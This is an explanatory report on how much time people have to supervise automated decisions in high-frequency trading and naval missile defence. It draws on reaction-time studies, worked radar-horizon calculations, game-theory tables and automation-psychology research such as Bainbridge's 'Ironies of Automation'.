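# Human control of machine-speed decisions in trading and missile defence

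## When is a machine too fast for the person supervising it?

Automated systems make some decisions faster than the people responsible for them can follow. People who run electronic trading and missile defence have worked with this problem for decades.

On the London Stock Exchange, trading programs race each other to reach prices that have just gone out of date. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, found about one such race a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

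On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile launched by Houthi forces in Yemen came within a nautical mile of a US destroyer in the Red Sea, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* describes the gun as an automated last line of defence. Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024) gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as roughly 1,100 km/h. At that speed, the missile was about six seconds from the hull.

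The trades in a London race happened too fast for a person to approve each one. Someone aboard the Gravely might just have managed to approve the shot, though it is less clear that the approval would have amounted to a judgement.

### Who acts, and who can stop it

Three common terms describe a person's role in a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time, either by design or because events move too fast.

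Writers differ on borderline cases of being "in the loop". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system. He treats control as a continuum and counts people as in the loop if they make "all or most decisions", so some actions could go through unapproved. He also points out that a supervisor controls the system only indirectly, by setting goals and stepping in when the computer's status report looks wrong. Naval engineers were already planning a similar arrangement when Ousborne (1993), in the technical digest of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called for more automation to shorten a ship's reaction time, together with command features that would let people direct and monitor the whole system.

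A system works by consent if it waits for a person's approval before acting, and by veto if it acts unless a person says no. Patriot has two operating modes, one for each. A trading desk that makes a trader release every large order works by consent, while a desk that lets an algorithm run with a trader near the stop button works by veto.

The consent and veto rules differ most when the crew answers too late. An interceptor that needs consent stays on its launcher and the missile arrives, whereas one that fires unless vetoed launches anyway, possibly at a friendly aircraft. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which mistake a late answer can cause, and late answers become more common as the time to decide gets shorter. The US Air Force imposed a consent rule in Iraq in 2003, after two mistaken shootdowns, by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation. In Hawley's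 judgement, engagements with short-range ballistic missiles are often over too quickly for that to be practical.

Human-machine teaming, a broader term, means dividing a task between people and automated systems. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from two defence research bodies, defines it more narrowly as a process in which feedback changes the behaviour of both sides. In its example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under rules that constrain it, and the drone's own classification of targets then changes what the operators do. An artillery piece does not meet this definition because it generates nothing its crew must respond to.

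The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) counts software with no physical form as a possible team member, and by that standard a trader and an execution algorithm could also be a team. This does not settle when the person does their part. Kaushal and colleagues distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which people do nothing after designing and starting the system, but they accept that teams need some autonomy when time is short. In those cases, a person may contribute by writing the rules for an action hours before it happens.

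### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the moment a person could first judge a situation and the last moment at which the judgement can change the outcome. Several steps have to fit inside it, one after another, and a simple subtraction shows whether they do:

spare time = decision window − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

If the result is negative, the person is out of the loop, whatever role the rules assign. A positive result means only that judgement was possible. Someone who has lost situation awareness (the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) needs longer to understand events and can use up the spare time without reaching a judgement.

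The minimum time a person needs to notice a signal and act on it is well measured. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 New Zealand adults press a mouse button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean response time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 without the delays of the screen and mouse. From a separate finger-tapping test, the researchers estimated that detection took about 131 milliseconds, which leaves roughly 100 for the movement.

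The task was far easier than any real watch. Participants had practised, a new target came within two seconds, and they had nothing to decide. They still missed about 3 per cent of the targets.

Responding to a cue that comes in two versions is slightly closer to making a choice than responding to a single cue. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* describes an experiment with left- and right-pointing arrows, in which participants pressed a key about 265 milliseconds after the right-pointing arrow appeared. The difference from the bull's-eye task should be given little weight, because Woods and colleagues note that equipment alone can add up to 100 milliseconds to such measurements. Real choices take longer, with more options and less clear cues.

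There is no comparable standard figure for how long an informed judgement takes, because that depends on how much the person has to understand. In a broadcast interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said that his ship could see ballistic missiles one to two minutes out, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* makes clear that those seconds have to cover both whether to engage and which weapon to use. Smith thought a proficient crew could manage. His figure measures the time available, not the time a person needs to judge well.

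*The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives both the average and the most common length of a race between traders.

| Event | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest race between trading programs | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Average race | 79 microseconds | NBER |
| Simple reaction to an expected signal | 213 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
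| Keypress after an arrow | about 265 milliseconds | *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* |
| Cruise missile covering its last nautical mile | about 6 seconds | arithmetic, from the speed in Tollast |
| Captain's judgement on a ballistic missile | 9–15 seconds available | Rev |
| Ballistic missile, from first sight to arrival | 1–2 minutes | Rev |

A human reaction takes more than 20,000 times as long as a trading race of the most common length, so a person cannot approve decisions during the race. Missile engagements last about as long as human thought does, so the dispute in that field is mostly about how good an approval can be in the time available.

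### A worked example: one ship, one missile

*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes three functions of a ship's self-defence system: detect, control and engage. Each function uses some of the available time, and the person supervising the system has only the remainder.

Suppose the ship's radar stands 20 m above the water and the missile skims the sea at 5 m. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the distance at which the two come into view of each other as

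d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

with heights in metres and distance in kilometres. The constant allows for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from a US Navy radar handbook, has the same rule in feet and nautical miles. Here d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km (27.6 before rounding).

Now allow 8 seconds for the system to form a track from the radar returns and classify it. Let the ship intercept at 5 km, and let the interceptor take 5 seconds to get there. The window is

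(27.6 km − 5 km) ÷ missile speed − 8 s − 5 s

A missile at 300 m/s takes about 75 seconds to cover the 22.6 km. The equipment needs 13 of those seconds, which leaves the person about 62. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile takes about 27 seconds and the person has about 14. The missile is almost three times as fast, but the person has less than a quarter of the time, because the equipment still needs 13 seconds.

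Four fast missiles may arrive at once from different bearings, which Boord and Hoffman call a simultaneous raid in *Missile Defense Problem*. One person then has those 14 seconds for all four, or about 3.5 seconds each.

Everything in this calculation except the horizon formula is an assumption, including both heights, both speeds, the 8 seconds, the 5 km and the 5 seconds of flight. Two further assumptions are that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon and that one person handles the four threats one at a time. Some of these assumptions have support. The slower speed is close to Tollast's figure for Houthi missiles, and Boord and Hoffman use a system reaction time of 10 seconds in an example.

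The interception distance is less certain, and it strongly affects the result. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a report that, before the Gravely's close call, US destroyers in the area had stopped such missiles at eight miles (about 13 km) or more. If the interception happens at 13 km and the interceptor still averages 1 km/s, the person has about 28 seconds against the slow missile. Against the fast one, the result is nearly 4 seconds below zero, which means the ship would have to fire before its own system had finished classifying the track.

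Crews can also gain time to decide before the radar detects anything. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, says in the Rev transcript that his crews learned to expect an attack five or ten minutes after a surveillance drone appeared. This warning gave a captain minutes to think through his response, although it could not identify a later blip on the screen.

### Three forms of the speed problem

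A machine may complete an action before a person can react. The London races are the clearest example. When a price moves, quotes at the old price are briefly wrong, and fast firms race to trade against them. Each race is worth only about two pounds in profit on average, according to NBER, but the races make up about 20 per cent of trading volume. No alarm, training or approval rule can enable a person to intervene during a race. People can decide beforehand what the program may do, and they can switch it off afterwards.

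Overload is a different problem, because each decision taken alone would be slow enough for a person to handle, as with the four missiles in the example. A raw count misleads because the load depends on how close together the decisions come. Task & Purpose mentions twelve attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles that the Houthis fired over ten hours. Spread evenly, that is about one every forty minutes, which would give a crew time to consider each, but the same fourteen within a minute would be too many. More staff can help with overload, as can software that sorts the urgent cases from the rest, but more staff would not help with a trading race that lasts microseconds. Trading also has an overload problem, since the 71,000 daily races in the FTSE 350, the index of the 350 largest London-listed companies, average more than two a second over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day.

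The hardest form of this problem to foresee is interaction, in which machines react to each other faster than anyone can understand the resulting pattern. The standard example is the flash crash of May 2010 in the United States. A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices, largely reversed within minutes, in which automated trading plays a part. Every program involved might do exactly what its owner wanted, so an owner who watches only their own program may have no reason to stop it.

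The decision window opens when someone could first recognise the pattern, and by then many of the actions that make it up have already happened. The pattern can also be hard to see in ordinary records. The usual order-book data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so a race between firms looks like an ordinary trade. Aquilina and colleagues therefore had to work from the messages that firms sent to the exchange.

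### In the loop on paper

Under a consent rule, the operator has about 3.5 seconds to approve a launch against each of the four fast missiles. Pressing a button takes perhaps a quarter of a second, so four approvals are physically easy, and the log will record a human decision for every launch. But in the roughly three seconds left for each missile, the operator can do little more than read the machine's label for the track and agree with it.

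Hawley thinks this is common. US air and missile defence has long required "positive human control", but he says nobody has ever clearly defined the term, and he has watched officials and developers declare the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He considers engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too brief for people to take part in directly at all. Hawley studied the system from its development onwards, but his is one expert's account of one family of weapons. It does not show how often operators elsewhere merely go along with the machine.

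More time would not always help. If the display shows only the computer's classification, and that classification is wrong, an operator cannot detect the error from the display, however long they look. Nor would more time help an operator who sees the error but lacks the authority to act on it.

The best reply draws on Commander Smith's confidence in his 9 to 15 seconds, which he attributes to his crew's proficiency. His account suggests that much of the judgement takes place in training and preparation, and that the captain mainly has to recognise a familiar situation. This is plausible for attacks like those the crew has practised, but less so for unusual ones, where a person is most needed. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and says that operators have to handle these if they have the time and expertise.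 Ambiguous situations also take the longest to understand.

A fair test of whether someone is really in the loop is whether they had enough time to find a reason to disagree with the machine. An operator with 62 seconds to deal with a single missile could query the track, call another ship or check for friendly aircraft. An operator with 3.5 seconds per missile would need to have a reason before the missiles came over the horizon.

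## Why does the time left for human decisions keep shrinking?

The time left for human decisions keeps shrinking partly because of competition. When the first to act takes the whole gain, even a tiny lead in speed is worth paying for, and all the competitors can end up faster but worse off.

Suppose two trading firms compete for opportunities worth 10 a day, and a faster connection costs 4 a day. Firms of equal speed each win half the opportunities, but if only one has the faster connection, it wins them all.

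| | B stays slow | B pays for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A pays for speed** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stays slow, A earns 6 with the upgrade and 5 without it. If B upgrades, A earns 1 with the upgrade and nothing without it. A therefore earns more by upgrading, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both upgrade and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 5 if neither had upgraded. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the speed race on stock exchanges as one.

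Once both firms have upgraded, they are level again, and the payoffs in the table apply equally to the next upgrade. Paying is better as long as the upgrade costs less than half the prize (here, less than 5). No speed is ever fast enough, because only the order of arrival matters.

### How a trader profits from a stale price

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, called the spread. Suppose it offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $500.01.

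1. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps. The fund is now worth about $500.05 a share.
2. The news reaches the New Jersey exchanges where the fund trades. The offer at $500.01 is still open, and it is now stale.
3. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. Other firms' programs send orders to buy at $500.01.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order is first, its sender gains 4 cents a share and the market maker loses 4 cents. If the cancellation is first, nobody gains.

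The prices in this example are invented, but the link between the two markets is real. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) covers trading from 2010 to 2012 in SPY, a large fund of this kind. SPY's trading rate rose about thirtyfold whenever the Chicago contract ticked up or down.

No firm in this example has secret information. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, the exchange would still have to put one message first. Market makers expect to lose some of these races, so they cover the losses by charging ordinary investors a wider spread. Batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and execute them together, would remove most of the reward for being first.

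### Measuring the race

Aquilina and colleagues got their data through the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator where two of them worked, which used its legal powers to request it from the London Stock Exchange. They had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. A recorder at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed each one. They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

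- At least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either some tried to trade while others tried to cancel, or at least two tried to trade.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second participant's message arrived too soon to be a response to the first.

To apply the last condition, the researchers added the time the exchange took to process and report the first message (typically about 150 microseconds) to the fastest reaction they observed (29 microseconds). They counted messages as simultaneous if the gap between them was shorter than this total, which they capped at 500 microseconds. Races made up 22 per cent of FTSE 100 trading volume under this definition, but 44 per cent under the most inclusive one, which allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds.

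A race's duration in the study is the winner's lead over the first loser, and the median was 46 microseconds. Leads were so small that in about 4 per cent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win. For the average FTSE 100 stock, all the day's races together lasted 0.043 seconds.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 42 per cent of those quotes, which means much of the money passed from slower participants to the fastest. The researchers estimate that the races cost roughly 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or about £5 on a £100,000 trade, and that eliminating them would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent.

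That comes to about £60 million a year in Britain. Their worldwide estimate for shares, $5 billion a year (with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), is much less certain because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to every stock market. They also say that ordinary households need not worry about the cost when planning their savings.

Newer studies often lack data on the failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines trades on CME, the Chicago futures exchange, that fall within microseconds of each other. The public data cannot show whether traders were reacting to the same news or to each other, or whether the timing results from how the exchange handles orders. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds that counts of races from public data can be too high, because unrelated orders sometimes arrive together by chance, or too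 low, because the data do not show the losers of real races.

Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that about ten participants on Eurex, the company's derivatives exchange, react to new market data in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products. The exchange's equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds, which leaves the firms no more than about 43 to react.

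Competition for speed has led some trading firms to start sending an order before even their machines have read the data that should prompt it. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the start of a data message. If the data don't justify the order, the firm's equipment changes the order's address during sending so that the network discards it. Eurex introduced a special address for this in 2020.

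How far this goes is in dispute. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that some competitors gain up to 6.4 nanoseconds by streaming malformed data to the Eurex exchange, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Eurex denies any such abuse and says the technique is allowed. A German court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance. The consultancy Celent repeats Mosaic's claim that the fastest reactions fell from 20 nanoseconds to 2 within three years, but this claim should be treated with caution because it comes from one side of the dispute.

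Much slower markets show the same trend. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies traders who exploit price differences on two exchanges, one of them the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. Over time, a growing share of the trading volume had shorter delays between the first and second steps, and the profit on each sequence fell. Growing competition would explain both changes, though some traders may just have stopped waiting for confirmation of the first step.

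For a human supervisor, the number of actions a program can take before the supervisor can react matters more than a difference of a few nanoseconds. Eurex allows up to 30,000 messages a second on each connection, so a program could send about 6,400 on one connection in the 213 milliseconds a simple human reaction takes.

### Deadlines and choices in missile defence

A missile crew faces a deadline more than a race. Intercepting a missile a millisecond earlier gains nothing if the interceptor already meets it far enough away. But crews now have less time to meet that deadline, partly for physical reasons.

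Faster missiles are the most obvious reason that crews have less time to decide. Missiles that fly lower also reduce the time available, because they come into view closer to the ship. For the ship's radar in the earlier example, a missile flying at 20 metres comes into view at about 37 km, compared with 28 km for one at 5 metres. That difference shortens the crew's warning by about 31 seconds for a slow missile (300 m/s) and about 11 seconds for a fast one (850 m/s). In a large salvo, the crew must also divide the remaining time among more targets.

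Intercepting missiles soon after launch also leaves people little time to decide. The US plans to do this with Golden Dome, a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors and some interceptors in orbit. Its estimated cost is $185 billion, according to Edwards (2026) in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*. The Space Force plans to demonstrate a first orbital interceptor capability in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

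In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) argue that a large missile attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot. An orbital interceptor can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. Hundreds of launches might each be within reach of several interceptors, which would have to be assigned to missiles within seconds. Physics sets that time limit, but it applies only because the designers chose to intercept missiles so early. Gopalaswamy and Dant support that choice, arguing that a later interception would come too late to matter.

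Other demands for speed come from doctrine. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel, the moderator described a move from improving platforms (aircraft, ships, satellites) to "optimizing on decision speed for competitive advantage". La Nación reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US–Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds. No missile's speed requires an answer within a millisecond, since a missile flying at 2 km a second covers only two metres in that time. Fast links are still useful when a computer has thousands of tracks to sort.

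General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take alone, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. A surprise attack would also begin while the system was in its peacetime setting, so someone would have to change the setting in the same few minutes that the automation was meant to save.

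Much of this is still only planned. Guetlein wanted nine companies to have the command-and-control software ready by summer 2026, according to the military communications association AFCEA. He said a test in autumn 2025 proved the approach to command and control right, Defense Daily reports, but he gave few details. In August he warned that work would stop without continued funding (Breaking Defense, *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns*, 2026).

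Faster software can also give people more time. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile and space threats. Military Times reports that results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. If a similar improvement cut the equipment's classification time in the ship example from 8 seconds to 2, the operator facing one fast missile would have about 20 seconds instead of 14. Commanders could leave those six seconds to the operator or use them to handle more targets. The request leaves that choice open because it covers software that can work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or automatically.

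### Does the side with a person in the loop lose?

Military planners often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but a person at the third keeps the whole cycle at "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless". An enemy that lets machines decide completes the cycle far sooner. The article limits this claim to certain kinds of decisions and does not call for a rush to autonomous killing.

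The human step attracts so much attention because its share of the cycle grows as software speeds up the other steps. Suppose observing and orienting take 60 seconds, a person takes 10 to decide, and acting takes 5. The person accounts for 13 per cent of the cycle. If software cuts the first 60 seconds to 1, the person accounts for 63 per cent, despite being no slower. Removing the person would then save most of the remaining time, but it would win a battle only if those 10 seconds changed the outcome.

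Faster decisions often do not fix failures in air defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount three recent failures that all came after detection. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody at the base could establish their intent or had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan after arriving at the same time as a returning friendly drone. In the Red Sea, US warships defeated hundreds of drones, but with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much as their targets. Firing sooner would not have solved the problem at Langley or lowered the cost of interception in the Red Sea. At Tower 22, it might have destroyed either the attacker or the friendly drone.

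Whether to wait for a person depends on the cost of each mistake. Waiting is better when

(reduction in the chance of a wrong shot) × (cost of a wrong shot) > (added chance of firing too late) × (cost of a missile getting through)

Suppose a human check reduces wrong shots from 2 per cent of engagements to 0.5 per cent, but makes 1 per cent of interceptions too late. Waiting is then worthwhile if a wrong shot does more than two-thirds as much harm as a missile getting through. In a peacetime sky full of airliners, a check can prevent many wrong shots. During a mass attack it prevents fewer and causes more late interceptions, which is a reasonable case for Guetlein's adjustable system. But if the person only approves what the machine proposes, the check prevents no wrong shots and only adds delay. The Cipher Brief article makes the same point about rubber-stamping.

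Trading firms can tolerate fast mistakes much more easily than missile-defence crews can, because a crew that shoots down an airliner cannot offset the mistake with a run of successes. Aquilina and colleagues found that about a fifth of trading races had produced a loss one second later. Firms compete in many races with small stakes, so the winners' gains cover those losses.

The evidence that rivals have removed people from weapons decisions is thin. The Cipher Brief article claims that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than America, but says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling". Its figures are about hacking, not about who approves a missile launch. They come from an industry tracker, which shows that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day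 in 2026. In the article's main military example, an Israeli system for selecting targets, people still approved the results. Rivals may have gone further in secret, since outsiders can rarely tell which mode a weapon is in.

This gap in the evidence matters because a military contest may not follow the trading table. Suppose the expected mistakes from removing people lower a country's payoff by 6, instead of the 4 in the trading example, and a country left behind gets −5 instead of 0. If both countries keep people, each gets 5. A country that removes them alone gets 4, so it has no reason to go first. But if its rival has already removed them, it gets −5 by keeping people and −1 by removing them. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other, and a false belief can be enough to lead both to remove people, leaving each with −1 instead of 5.

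Those who worry more about falling behind reply that waiting for proof is also dangerous. Mark Walter, an executive at the defence contractor Amentum, argues in Federal News Network that hypersonic weapons have made even a few seconds' delay potentially ruinous, and that slowness could weaken deterrence. He too wants automation to support human decisions under proper oversight. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the concern is reasonable, because a rival could switch a weapon to automatic mode overnight, while building and testing a defence against it would take years. That justifies preparing and testing automatic modes, but not using them routinely. Routine use can be justified for close-in defence and interception soon after launch, even without evidence about rivals, because an incoming missile leaves the defender the same few seconds however long the enemy took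 to approve the launch. It usually can't be justified on those grounds for a planned attack, because the attacker chooses when to start and can take time to check the targets first.

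## What does supervising fast automation do to attention and judgement?

People who supervise automation tend to notice its failures late and take longer to work out what has gone wrong. They also sometimes accept wrong answers they could have checked. More reliable automation can make this worse, because a supervisor who rarely finds a mistake gets little practice and has little reason to keep looking.

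The calculation for the ship and its missiles assumed an alert operator who already understood the situation. A real operator may need part of the spare time to work out what is happening, or may save time by accepting the machine's answer without checking it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of these difficulties comes from a psychologist, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run continuous production from a control room. Her argument has four premises:

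1. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.
2. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. Both fade without use.
4. A fault usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, after less practice.

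She concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may also make it swing, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused the swings. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

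Even a practised supervisor cannot check in real time that a computer is following fully specified rules, because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why the supervisor's view should prevail in a disagreement if the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

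She advised that failures that develop within seconds must have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said, the process should not be built.

The argument about lost skills fits missile defence better than trading, because no trader ever raced for stale quotes by hand in microseconds. Trading supervisors mainly need to recognise abnormal behaviour and stop it. To do that, they still need to know how the program normally behaves, and Bainbridge warned that automation can hide the signs of trouble. An automatic controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault may hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate.

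*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though the training, procedures and automation they design rarely succeed unless people adapt. In air defence, that variation could include an operator questioning a track that the software has labelled hostile.

### Watching for rare mistakes

People watching for rare events get worse at detecting them as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Citing studies that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display.

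She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that automatic alarms must do it, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit is best treated as a rule of thumb for displays on which almost nothing happens. A crew under attack has plenty to look at, but spreading events out to relieve overload can bring the vigilance problem back. In the ten-hour Houthi attack, the average gap between targets was forty minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge's limit. Those crews knew they were in danger, which should have helped them stay alert, whereas someone on watch in peacetime might go months without a real target.

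More reliable automation makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisor is less prepared for each one. Suppose a program makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and a supervisor needs five seconds to check each decision. The supervisor will find a mistake about every 83 minutes, on average. If the program becomes ten times as reliable, the average wait rises to almost 14 hours.

This makes it hard to tell from ordinary operations whether a supervisor is still paying attention. For most of those 14 hours, an attentive supervisor and an inattentive one would produce the same records.

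### Taking back control

Researchers call people's slow recovery after automation fails the out-of-the-loop problem. In one experiment, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) automated a navigation task and then failed. Participants took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Those who had kept more control while the system worked lost less awareness.

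According to Bainbridge, people running a process keep in mind the current readings as well as their own predictions and half-made decisions about what to do next. These take time to build up, and manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.

Air defence crews do not have 15 minutes once a missile comes over the horizon. In the earlier example, the operator facing one fast missile had about 14 seconds. If it took, say, 10 seconds to work out what a failed system had been tracking, about 4 would remain for the decision and the launch. Even a small fraction of the time that Bainbridge describes would use up all 14 seconds.

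Keeping part of the task may help people stay ready. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a weapon-release task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots tracked more accurately under both degrees of automation than under manual control. But they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which supports leaving the release decision to them.

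Researchers on automated driving study a similar handover. They usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks the driver to resume control to the driver's first steering or braking. This time may be a poor guide to when the driver understood the situation. It is also harder to apply to missile defence, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a missile operator sees symbols on a screen, drawn by software that may have failed.

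Even the effect of automation on a driver's attention is uncertain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews earlier research on partly automated cars. Some experiments showed a marked increase in glances away from the road, but the overall findings were mixed, as were those on mental workload. Drivers' takeover times are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many seconds a missile operator needs.

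### How much automation is too much?

An automated system might only gather information, or it might also interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, instead of giving each task entirely to a person or a machine.

The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but makes failures worse, just as taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their main evidence is an earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them published with another colleague.

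The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether results rose or fell as automation increased. A score of +1 means the result rose at every step, −1 means it fell at every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with more automation | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
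| Performance after automation fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

Automation clearly helped during normal operation. The evidence of harm was weaker and less consistent. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found that automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The loss was steepest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, while its correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68. In missile defence, the boundary lies between software that marks a track as probably hostile and software that recommends a launch. People who choose the action themselves may stay more aware of the situation, which would help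 them when the software fails.

Under the consent rule, if the software recommends the launch and the person only approves it, the software has already chosen the action. On this evidence, recovery from a failure is worse once the software makes that choice.

The −0.90 figure deserves caution because the researchers looked for the boundary after their main analysis and based the estimate on at most six experiments. They also used rankings, which show whether performance got worse but not by how many seconds or errors. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel new to the task.

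Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on experienced operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with faults, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

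Wickens and colleagues reply that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer support fails or gives wrong instructions. In this experiment, a valve in the plant stuck while the support kept working, so more support should have made the problem easier to deal with. They also object that the awareness test asked which readings were important, but not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

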